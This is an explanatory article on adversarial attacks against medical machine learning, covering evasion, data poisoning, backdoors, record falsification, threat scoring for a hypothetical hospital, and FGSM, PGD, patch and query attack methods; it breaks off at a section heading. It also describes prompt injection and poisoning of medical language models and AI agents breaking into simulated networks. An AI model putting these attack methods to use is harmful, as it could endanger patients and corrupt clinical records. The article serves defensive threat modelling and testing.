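# Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning and health data

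## Kinds of attack on medical machine learning, and how corrupting data differs from evasion

Medical machine learning uses statistical models, fitted to past cases, to read scans, score patients' risks, check insurance claims and draft clinical notes. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make such models fail and how to prevent it. The field centers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers first described such inputs formally in 2004, in work on how spammers got past email filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute them against neural networks.

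Medicine came into this literature in 2018, when Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked three medical image classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* and argued that health care might be unusually exposed. In the month the paper appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it had cleared the first computer vision system to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. An attacker may alter the input to a medical model, corrupt the data from which it learns, or corrupt the patient's record itself, and the defences differ in each case.

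### One chest X-ray, from scanner to training set

A breathless patient has a chest X-ray. The machine saves the image in DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, and sends it to the PACS, the system the hospital uses to store and distribute scans. The PACS forwards a copy to a model that estimates the probability of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). A radiologist looks at the image and the estimate and writes a report, perhaps starting from a language model's draft. The report goes into the patient's record and a claim goes to the insurer. A year or two later, a developer retrieves the image from the archive, derives a label from the report, and uses both to train the next version of the model.

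An attacker can interfere before an image is captured. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who attaches an adversarial patch, a small printed pattern, to the lens of a retinal camera so that an outside company's software classifies every eye as diseased. The resulting file accurately records what came through the lens. In principle, a suitably shaped object in an X-ray beam could have the same effect.

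Once the file exists, someone with access to the PACS, or to the network around it, can add a pneumothorax that the patient does not have, or file another person's image under the patient's name. Between the PACS and the model, an attacker can add a pattern too faint for the radiologist to see. Someone who can only submit images to the model may still learn something about the patients in its training data, and the supplier may have shipped the model with a hidden fault. An attacker can also plant text in the record to redirect the language model that drafts the report, which is called prompt injection. False images and labels in the archive can end up in the next training run.

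An attack at one of these entry points can carry over to others. If nobody notices the painted-in pneumothorax, the radiologist reports it, the report supplies the label, and the false case becomes training data. Finlayson and colleagues thought that checks along the whole pipeline were possible in theory but would be extremely costly and hard to implement. Each hospital therefore has reason to work out early which of these changes it most needs to catch.

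### When the attacker acts and what they know

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to fit example data. At inference, the finished model is used on new cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this second stage deployment. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data, labels, model parameters or code during training. Evasion happens at inference, as do the privacy attacks that the taxonomy covers. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker trains the model to go wrong when it meets a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and then presents that pattern at inference.

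Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows, as well as in when they occur. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume it to measure the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internal workings and relies on sending it queries or building a substitute model. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

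The pneumothorax model of Finlayson and colleagues shows how white-box and black-box attacks can differ in effect. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on a public collection of chest X-rays, and its accuracy with no attack present was 94.9%. They then changed the pixels, within a tight limit, in whichever direction most increased the model's error. With white-box access, this cut accuracy to 0%, and the model gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. For the black-box version, they computed the changes on a second network that they had trained separately. The altered images cut the first network's accuracy to 15.1%.

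In the attack behind the second figure, the substitute had the same architecture as its target, so under the NIST definitions the attack is closer to grey-box, and an attacker who guessed the architecture wrong might do less well. But the architecture may not be hard to guess. Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all the most successful medical image models of the time came from a small set of public networks, which developers had adapted to the task.

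### The NIST taxonomy

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) sorts attacks on clinical models by whether the attacker controls the input, wants information about the training data, or wants to change how the model will behave in future. Vassilev and colleagues use a more detailed classification. They separate predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number, from generative AI, which outputs text or images. Within each, they classify attacks by stage, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows. Their index groups the attacks under five headings, each with an identifier that a hospital can cite in a risk register.

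| Class and identifier | What the attacker is after | Routes into predictive models | Routes into generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (NISTAML.01) | Stopping others from getting timely, reliable service | Data and model poisoning; inputs that make the model waste time and energy | Data poisoning; prompt injection, direct or through outside documents |
| Integrity (NISTAML.02) | Outputs that suit the attacker | Evasion; targeted, backdoor and model poisoning | Data poisoning, including targeted and backdoor forms; prompt injection |
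| Privacy (NISTAML.03) | Restricted information about the training data, the model or connected data | Membership inference; reconstruction of training data; inference of its overall properties; copying of the model | Extraction of training data or hidden instructions; membership inference; prompt injection |
| Misuse (NISTAML.04) | Outputs that the owner has tried to block | No such class | Prompt injection, including jailbreaks |
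| Supply chain (NISTAML.05) | A way in through someone else's model or component | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

Supply chain is a slightly odd fit for this list because it refers to where an attack comes from, while the other headings describe what an attack is for. Readers copying identifiers may want to check for a newer version, because the NIST web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins.

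Each class of attack has a medical example. For availability attacks, Vassilev and colleagues cite poisoning attacks on models that learn from tables of health data. These attacks make a model's answers worse overall. The hospital would probably notice and switch the model off, which some attackers would consider a success.

The chest X-ray with the faint added pattern is an integrity attack on a predictive model. For generative models, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports experiments in which researchers tampered with either the instructions given to language models or the examples used to adapt them. The attacks led the models to recommend ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models also produced plausible reasons for wrong conclusions, so a reader without medical training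 would struggle to spot the errors.

Privacy attacks can do harm even when no record leaks. Membership inference uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given person's data was in its training set. If that training data came from a study of people with a rare disease, learning that someone was in it reveals their diagnosis. *Prospects for AI clinical summarization* describes a test by Zhang and colleagues on partially synthetic patient data, which generative models made from two American sources, Vanderbilt University Medical Center and the All of Us Research Program. Their attacks identified contributors with up to 80% precision, meaning that at best four in five of the people they flagged had been in the source data.

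Misuse would include a user persuading a hospital's chatbot to explain how to forge a prescription after it had refused. Here the attacker is the user, who exploits abilities the chatbot already has. In a supply-chain attack, a clinic might download a ready-made chest X-ray network that contains a backdoor and adapt it to local patients. Adapting the network may not remove the backdoor, because researchers have built backdoors that survive this step, as Vassilev and colleagues note in their discussion of generative models.

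Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy leaves ordinary cyberattacks on the surrounding computers to older classifications. It therefore excludes ransomware that locks the PACS, even though such an attack would deprive the model of every scan. It also excludes much of what a forger might do to a scan to fool a radiologist, because its index has no entry for deceiving people through the record. A hospital that used the index as its only checklist would miss this kind of falsification.

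### Evasion, falsification and poisoning compared

Evasion manipulates the input to a trained model to cause a wrong output, without affecting the model's training. Falsification changes a scan, signal or record so that it misrepresents the patient to both people and models. Poisoning corrupts the data or updates from which a model learns, so that the trained model behaves incorrectly.

| | Evasion | Falsification | Poisoning |
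|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The input to a trained model | What the scan, signal or record states about the patient | Training examples, labels or model updates |
| When | At inference, or just before capture | At collection, in storage or in transit | Before or during training, including retraining |
| How long the change lasts | One prediction per altered input; longer if a patch stays on the device | Until someone corrects the record and every copy of it | As long as the model stays in use, and longer if its successor learns from the same data |
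| Who else it deceives | Usually nobody directly, though a clinician may trust the wrong output | Clinicians, insurers, other models and perhaps the patient | Everyone who relies on the model for the affected cases |
| What would reveal it | Comparison with a fingerprint of the file from the moment of capture, unless the change came earlier | The same comparison, if the change came after capture; otherwise earlier scans, the source device or a repeat test | A general fall in accuracy if the damage is broad; inspection of the training data and the model if it is narrow |

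The fingerprint in the last row is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if even one pixel does. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, suggested storing a hash when the image is captured, so that investigators could later compare it with the hash of the image that reached the model. This is a good check against tampering in the PACS or on the network, but it is useless against the patch on the lens, because the stored hash is computed from an image that was already compromised.

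Evasion and falsification call for different checks. Suppose an insurer pays to have a mole removed only when a classifier labels it as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could falsify the claim by submitting a photograph of someone else's melanoma. The insurer can check for this with software that compares the new image with the patient's earlier ones, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as individual as fingerprints. The dermatologist could instead use evasion, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of the patient's own harmless mole so that the classifier labels it as melanoma. This image would pass the identity check. A human reviewer would see an ordinary mole, but would have little ground for objecting if the dermatologist chose borderline cases, on which specialists disagree.

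Evasion attacks can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. A clinical security test that covers only computed perturbations may therefore miss simpler attacks.

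Poisoning takes longer to notice than evasion. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical case in which an insider adds about 250 corrupted images to a training set of a million (0.025%) through routine contributions. The resulting model misses early lung cancers more often in some demographic groups. Because the pattern resembles known disparities, nobody raises an alarm, and a retrospective review finds the cause only years later. The scans in the clinic have not been altered, so checking them one at a time would never reveal the poisoning, and overall accuracy might barely change. Vassilev and colleagues say that standard performance measures usually expose poisoning that damages the whole model, but they describe narrowly targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

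### Two meanings of "integrity"

Security staff and machine-learning researchers mean different things by "integrity". In the taxonomy, an integrity violation is an attack that forces a system to perform badly at its intended task and produce the output the attacker wants. Vassilev summarized this in a conference presentation as "Cause incorrect model output". Evasion and several kinds of poisoning are integrity violations.

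In information security, integrity is a property of data. NIST's glossary entry for *data integrity* defines it as the absence of unauthorised alteration in storage, processing or transit. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy statute, similarly requires organisations to protect electronic patient information from improper alteration or destruction, according to the *HIPAA Security Series* (2005) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. CMS suggests using checksums (short codes much like hashes) and digital signatures to check data integrity.

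An attack can violate the integrity of a model's output, the integrity of the data, or both. The patch on the lens makes the model's output wrong but leaves every stored byte as the camera wrote it. A forged X-ray that no model reads is a serious breach of data integrity but not an attack on machine learning. An intruder who adds a faint pattern to a file as it leaves the PACS violates both kinds of integrity. A vendor who promises "integrity protection" may mean only checksums, which don't protect against a patch, so a buyer should ask which kind the product covers.

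"Data-integrity compromise" here means any unauthorised change to data during collection, storage, transmission or training. It covers falsification and poisoning, but covers evasion only when the attacker had no authority to alter the data.

### A false blood pressure

Some cases fit more than one column of the table. Suppose a hospital's model uses patient records to estimate each patient's risk of deteriorating, and intensive care gives priority to high scores. A nurse who is worried about a patient and thinks the score may be too low enters a systolic blood pressure of 84 instead of the measured 118. The score rises sharply, and the patient gets an intensive care bed.

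Entering a false blood pressure of 84 to change a trained model's score is evasion, because it alters the model's input. It is also falsification, which is the more useful name because the number stays in the chart after the model has produced its score. The next doctor may read 84 and treat the patient for shock they do not have. If the practice spread through the ward, the hospital's next model would learn from patients who apparently did well with dangerously low pressure, and might underestimate the risk to patients whose pressure really is that low. This would have the same effect as poisoning, though nobody intended it.

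Whether the nurse breached data integrity depends on how literally one reads the definitions. Overwriting a correct reading would clearly be a breach, even with a valid login, because CMS counts intentional improper changes by an organisation's own staff. If 84 was the first value entered, a strict reader could object that no data had been changed. The *Data Integrity* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, supports this objection. It quotes an industrial control systems standard that applies the term to the constancy of data values, not to the information they represent. That reading is too narrow for clinical purposes, because the nurse was authorised to record a measurement, not to invent one, and the entry made the patient's record false. The distinction still matters for detection, because a checksum tests only whether a value has changed, so the 84 would pass. Only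 the cuff's own log, the neighbouring readings or a second measurement would reveal that it was false.

Evasion can involve little or no falsification. In an invented example from Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, a note mentions "back pain" and "chronic alcohol abuse", and a model rates the patient's risk of opioid abuse as high. Rewriting the phrases as "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol dependence" lowers the rating to low, though a doctor would learn much the same from either version. In a real example from billing, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for component conditions such as hypertension rather than for metabolic syndrome, which insurers were likely to refuse in combination with obesity. The codes were all true, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues place such adjustments in a grey zone between fraud and well-meant practice. A hospital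 or insurer that looks only for unauthorised changes to data will not find them.

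## Working out who might attack a clinical model and what they can reach

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can change. A hospital needs one before it starts testing, because nobody has time to test a clinical model against every attack in the NIST taxonomy, and a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another.

### Four questions to ask about each model

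1. Which decisions does the model affect? Indirect effects count too, such as a bill that follows from a drafted note.
2. Who gains if one of those decisions is wrong?
3. What can each of those people change: the input, the record, the training data or the model itself?
4. What simpler route would give them the same result?

Some American insurers use predictive models to refuse payment for opioid prescriptions when a patient or doctor looks risky. In an example from Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, the attacker is a doctor who is certain that her patient needs OxyContin but expects the model to refuse it. She can edit the patient's record, so she could add phrases or billing codes that an algorithm had picked out because they guarantee approval.

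The decision here is whether the insurer pays. The doctor, the patient and anyone who resells pills could gain from a wrong approval, while the insurer saves money on a wrong refusal. The doctor controls the note, the patient controls only what they tell the doctor, and the insurer controls the model. Appealing a refusal is simpler for the doctor than learning which phrases win approval, but she has good reason to learn them if an appeal takes two weeks instead of five minutes.

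Who might attack a model and what they can reach also affect how much a defence is worth. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, measure exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. They use this to decide when to replace an ordinary model with a robust one, which is harder to fool but usually less accurate on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others, and that all errors are equally harmful. The two models then break even when z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, switching is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

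That figure leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing for a robust model. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption that all errors do equal harm. If an error caused by an attack does c times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even loss becomes cpA / (1 − p + cp). With c at 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the hospital could give up about 8.7 points. The case for a robust model can therefore depend on the rate of attack and the relative harm, neither of which a laboratory test of the model will measure.

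### Five kinds of attacker

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the fullest list of possible attackers in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 101 papers from the previous ten years on the security and privacy of healthcare AI. They also reviewed 3,162 medical journal articles that showed how medicine was using AI.

| Attacker | Usual access | Possible motives |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Data they supply themselves, especially in telemedicine | Hiding a stigmatised condition; moving up a surgical waiting list |
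| Practitioners | Queries to the model and control of its inputs, without knowledge of its workings | Billing for unnecessary or fictitious treatment |
| Machine-learning service providers | Training data and sometimes the model itself | Learning about patients from their data |
| Insurers and other third parties | Little of their own, so they are likelier to work with someone else | Profits that depend on the model's outputs |
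| Cybercriminals | Whatever they can break into, such as a PACS or an outdated operating system | Ransom, stolen data, disruption |

Researchers usually treat service providers as "honest but curious", meaning that they run the model faithfully but may look at data they should not see. This is an assumption about their motives, since many could alter the model if they chose. A company running a drug trial would count as a third party, but it may hold the trial's images, which gives it far more access than an insurer has.

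Attackers can also combine their access. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues assumed that a dishonest provider with full knowledge of a model was helping a practitioner make healthy patients look ill. They attacked BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and text. Changes too faint to see cut its accuracy to 5% on 100 images that it had previously classified correctly.

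Attackers with less access usually did worse. Chang and colleagues trained six kinds of model on intensive care records to predict which patients would die. They first considered an attacker who could reverse training labels at random but knew nothing about the data or the model. With 10% of the labels reversed, five of the six models lost almost no accuracy, and the sixth fell from 86.5% to 77.6%. An attacker who could alter both the training data and the later inputs needed to change only 1% of the training records to plant a backdoor in one of the simpler models. That model then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 94% of the time when the trigger was present. A threat model should therefore record which kinds of access one person, or two people working together, could have at once.

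Published research covers these threats unevenly. Of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 43.8% concerned evasion and only 8.2% concerned attacks on availability. Image diagnosis was the subject of 41.1%, and predicting patients' risk of disease was the subject of 2%. They found no studies of attacks on AI for surgical robots or for guidance during operations, and none of poisoning attacks on automated clinical coding.

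Some of this imbalance probably reflects which data researchers can get. Chang and colleagues note that most healthcare data is private, so attack research has to rely on public datasets and controlled experiments, and public collections of X-rays are easy to find. A hospital that set its priorities by counting papers would put its X-ray model first and its risk score near the bottom, even if it used the risk score to allocate intensive care beds. Reporting standards for clinical AI do little to correct this, because two widely used ones, TRIPOD and CONSORT-AI, did not require any security analysis at the time of the survey.

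### The dispute over incentives

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argue, mostly on financial grounds, that health care is a plausible place for adversarial attacks to move from research into practice. American insurers process billions of claims a year, and their approvals and refusals direct trillions of dollars. Providers want to be paid as much as possible, and insurers want to pay as little as possible. Medical fraud was already a $250 billion industry, much of it subtle. Some providers systematically bill for more expensive services than they performed (upcoding), and some doctors exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted.

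Insurers have responded with automated fraud detectors, and some have begun to ask for images or text as proof. Each new check blocks a simple trick, so fraudsters who want to continue need a cleverer one. On this view, upcoding eventually leads to perturbed images.

Companies seeking drug approval may also have a motive to attack a model. The US Food and Drug Administration has expressed interest in letting algorithms measure the outcomes of clinical trials. If it did, a company could add faint noise to the images taken after treatment to get the result it wanted. Finlayson and colleagues (2018) cite an estimate that the median cancer drug had brought in $1.67 billion by four years after approval. They also imagine a dishonest insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer could add noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients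 qualified.

These cases are hypothetical, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. But fraudsters don't need one. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures without having to fool an image classifier, and was sentenced to 22 years in prison. Chang and colleagues cite a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. In China, *Medical Fraud and Abuse Detection System Based on Machine Learning* reports that officials inspected 197,000 medical institutions in 2018 and found violations at nearly a third, though that figure covers more than deliberate fraud.

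Security researchers in other fields have reached similar conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns software that detects network intrusions. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever evaded such software using gradients, the calculations behind most faint perturbations. Simple changes made blindly are more practical for an attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, reports that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues conclude that many attacks on machine learning are too unlikely, or too easy to block by other means, to justify robust models.

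Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that attacks can be hard to distinguish from workarounds. He defines a workaround as an input designed to make a model correct a mistake, the opposite of an adversarial example. Workarounds are routine wherever software makes decisions. Welfare caseworkers in Ontario, for instance, learned to enter clients' details in ways that produced the decisions they thought right. Researchers in a laboratory can easily tell a workaround from an attack because they know the correct answer, but in a clinic it is often unknown. A doctor who adjusts the input for a borderline case could be cheating the insurer or protecting the patient from a model's mistake.

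Slee therefore worries that defences will punish both. He objects especially to the proposal to store hashes of clinical data, which he thinks would reduce doctors to supervised data-entry clerks. He also argues that treating the provider as the likely attacker adopts the insurer's point of view, and that Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues largely neglect attacks by insurers.

The point about insurers is fair, although the 2018 paper does include an insurer. The objection about hashes seems overstated, because hashes would not stop the doctor with the opioid patient from choosing her words before she saved the note. But Slee is right that a threat model has to specify whose idea of a wrong answer it uses. An insurer and a hospital could answer the second question about the same model with opposite lists of suspects.

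The two sides disagree less about the present than about whether easier methods of fraud will keep working. The Florida dermatologist had no use for adversarial noise because nobody ran his images through a classifier. If an insurer had done so, he might have stopped or looked for a way to fool it. The incentive to attack a model depends on how much money is tied to its output and how well other checks block ordinary fraud, and a single new payment rule can change both.

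### Incidents, demonstrations and scenarios

A threat model for medical AI should distinguish between real incidents, researchers' demonstrations and invented scenarios, because only real incidents help to show how often attacks happen. Discussions of such attacks often treat all three as equally good evidence.

Recent incidents in hospitals mostly involve theft and disruption. On August 12, 2026, an intruder copied files on patients and trainee doctors from HCA Healthcare, an American hospital company (Bruce, 2026, *HCA data breach hits more than 15,000 people*). The health records company Veradigm disclosed another theft in September. Intruders took credentials from one of its vendors and used them to download patients' personal data, including some Social Security numbers (Greig, 2026, *Electronic health record company says customer data stolen in breach*). Veradigm said they got no clinical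 data. The Health Management Academy counted 65 cyberattacks that had interfered with patient care since 2022 (Van Alstin, 2026, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*). The Academy used news reports and announcements, and found that hospitals had not reported some of the incidents to the federal government.

None of these accounts describes an intruder changing a patient's record or misleading a clinical model, but this is limited evidence that such attacks don't happen, because they could go unnoticed. A hospital notices at once when its systems go down, and thieves often advertise stolen data, but staff might mistake a few altered blood results for clerical errors. In the Veradigm case, the intruders entered through a vendor's legitimate connection, and a connection with permission to write as well as read could have let them alter data.

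Demonstrations show what an attacker could do under stated conditions. They include the attacks on image classifiers by Finlayson and colleagues in 2018, the experiments by Chang and colleagues, and researchers' tests of the medical chatbot Doctronic. Other demonstrations concern access. SC Media's *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (2026) describes how Dahvid Schloss, whom organisations hire to test their security by attacking it, posed as a new employee and persuaded a nurse to let him into a restricted records room. He also found that MRI machines and other important devices often shared a network with the guest Wi-Fi, and that patient data crossed that network unencrypted.

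Scenarios such as the trial sponsor, the dishonest insurer and the insider who poisons a set of lung scans are useful for working out what an attacker would need, but they don't show how often such attacks happen. Forecasts don't show this either. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) repeats a market report's prediction that 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems through 2022 would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. A hospital shouldn't enter that number in a risk register as a measured rate.

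### AI agents and the cost of breaking in

Many threat models rest on the now much weaker assumption that outsiders cannot reach the model, its training data or the PACS without rare skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. Just months earlier, in April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

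GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Alert defenders would make a hospital's network harder to break into, but a hospital that still runs Windows XP or puts its MRI scanners on the guest Wi-Fi is poorly secured.

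Criminals are already using AI agents, though not necessarily the strongest ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency says attacks are getting cheaper largely because attackers can combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. It also says that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit is new.

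Easier break-ins make several attacks on clinical models more practical. An intruder who copies the model file can mount a white-box attack instead of a black-box one. An intruder with write access to the PACS can falsify scans and poison the next model trained on them, perhaps altering more than the small share of records that researchers usually consider realistic. Raff and colleagues dismiss some attacks as unlikely unless the victim has been negligent, but that judgment may not hold for a hospital that has put off its updates for years.

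Motives have changed less. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. An extortionist who can get into a hospital for $50 will probably still lock its files, because that makes money. It therefore makes sense to raise every access score and leave the motive scores mostly unchanged.

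### Scoring the threats to an example hospital

A hypothetical hospital uses two models. The first looks for pneumothorax on chest X-rays and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's queue, though a radiologist eventually reads every film. The second is a language model that drafts discharge notes for a doctor to sign. It reads the patient's record, including messages that patients send through the hospital's website, and looks up the hospital's drug guidelines. Billing staff assign codes from the signed note. An outside company runs the language model, and office computers can connect directly to the image archive (PACS).

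The hospital scores each threat from 1 to 3 on motive, access, harm and concealment. For motive, 3 means a strong, proven reason to attack. For access, 3 means the attacker already has what they need or could get it cheaply. For harm, 1 means a small loss or a minor effect on one patient; 2 means many false claims or records, or a serious privacy breach; and 3 means possible deaths or the loss of a whole service. For concealment, 3 means the hospital would probably not notice. Motive and access together are a rough measure of how likely an attack is, and harm and concealment of how much damage it would do. The scores are judgments made for this example, so multiplying them gives only a rough way to sort the threats.

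| Threat | Motive | Access | Harm | Concealment | Product | Simpler route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors word their entries so that drafted notes list more serious diagnoses | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 54 | Choose the costlier billing code by hand |
| The language model's supplier keeps and studies patients' notes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 36 | License the data openly |
| Criminals lock the PACS and the records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 27 | None; this is the simple route |
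| An intruder adds or removes a pneumothorax on stored X-rays | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | Lock or steal the files |
| A patient writes a message designed to steer the draft | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | Tell the doctor the same thing |
| A drug company plants favourable text in the guidelines | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Market the drug to doctors |
| An insurer persuades the supplier to leave out costly diagnoses | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Refuse the claim |
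| A doctor adds a faint pattern to an X-ray so that the triage model flags it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Order the follow-up scan directly |

The drug company is on the list because *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* names pharmaceutical companies among those who might exploit a medical language model.

The top threat is doctors using the language model to upcode, which is barely a technical attack. Doctors already know how to upcode, and the model mostly gives them a new way to do it and something else to blame. Comparing a sample of billed diagnoses with the patients' measurements and test results would help more than testing the model, because it would catch upcoding done with or without the model.

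The supplier's second place depends on a guess about its motive. If the hospital had good evidence that the company deletes its notes, it might lower the motive score to 1, and the product of the supplier's scores would fall from 36 to 18. Changing each doubtful score by one is a useful way to check whether the ranking would change.

The two threats that tie at 27 need different responses. Ransomware is common and impossible to miss, so the hospital should keep offline backups and practise working without its computers. Altered X-rays are probably rare, but a radiologist might act on one without suspecting anything, so the hospital should store a hash of each image at capture and check it before anyone reads the image. Moving the PACS to a separate network would help with both threats. If it lowered the access score from 3 to 2, each product would drop to 18.

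The faint pattern on the X-ray, the kind of attack researchers have studied most, ranks last. In this hospital the triage model affects only the order of the queue, and a doctor who wants a CT scan can order one directly. But suppose an insurer decides to pay for a CT scan only when the triage model has flagged the X-ray. Ordering a scan directly would no longer get it covered, so the motive score would rise to 3. A dishonest doctor would choose borderline films, so the concealment score would also rise to 3. The product would go from 4 to 18 with no change to the model.

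## Testing image and signal models against small, deliberate changes

If the insurer does start paying for CT scans only when the triage model has flagged the X-ray, the hospital needs to know how small a change to the X-ray would flip the model's output. Testers find out by attacking the model themselves. Their methods are much the same for X-rays, skin photographs, pathology slides and electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), because a model receives all of these as long lists of numbers.

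### How tiny changes add up

During training, software calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. It then calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and training adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker who has the model can keep the parameters fixed and instead calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one number for each pixel. The sign of that number shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would increase the loss.

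The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total score into a probability. Take a grey X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. In a file with 256 grey levels, the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255. Suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.02, ignoring their signs, and that a healthy patient's film scores −1.99, which means a 12% probability of pneumothorax. The attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by one grey level and darkens every pixel that has a negative weight by one. Each change pushes the score up a little, and together they raise it by

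50,176 × 0.02 × 1/255 ≈ 3.9

The new score is about 1.94, and the probability is 87%.

If each pixel changed by one grey level, up or down at random, most of the effects on the score would cancel out. The typical shift in the score would grow only with the square root of the number of pixels, which is 224. It would be about 224 × 0.02 × 1/255 ≈ 0.02, so the probability would stay at about 12%. The attacker's pattern therefore shifts the score roughly 200 times as much as random noise of the same size.

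Finlayson and colleagues report a general view that adversarial examples arise from the parts of deep networks that behave linearly, even though the networks as a whole are nonlinear. Using a simpler model doesn't avoid the problem, since *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that linear models are vulnerable too.

### One step, many steps and patches

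The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same idea to a deep network in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and ε is the most that any pixel's value may change. The method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, not its magnitude.

A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one by the end of a large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

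xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size is α. After each step, Clip limits each pixel's total change from its original value to ε, and most software also keeps brightness between 0 and 1. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker reverses the sign of the step to lower the loss for that answer.

FGSM and PGD normally produce a new pattern for each image. An attacker can also average the gradient over many images to find one universal pattern that works on most of them. In a patch attack, the attacker changes only a small area, but by any amount, and chooses its contents to work on average across many images, positions, rotations and sizes. Anyone looking at the image can see the patch, but the attacker can apply it without access to the file, as with the patch on the retinal camera's lens.

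### Attacks without the model's parameters

The black-box attack on the pneumothorax model was a transfer attack, in which the attacker alters images to fool a substitute network and hopes that they also fool the target. The attacker needs no access to the target until submitting the finished image.

Query attacks work by submitting images directly to the target model. In a Square attack, the attacker changes a randomly placed square of pixels, submits the image, and keeps the change if the model's score moves towards a wrong classification. A boundary attack needs only the model's final label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and gradually moves it towards the patient's real image while keeping the wrong label. Both attacks can take many queries for one image. A supplier can slow them down by limiting queries and looking for runs of nearly identical submissions,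 but neither measure affects transfer attacks.

### The early medical experiments

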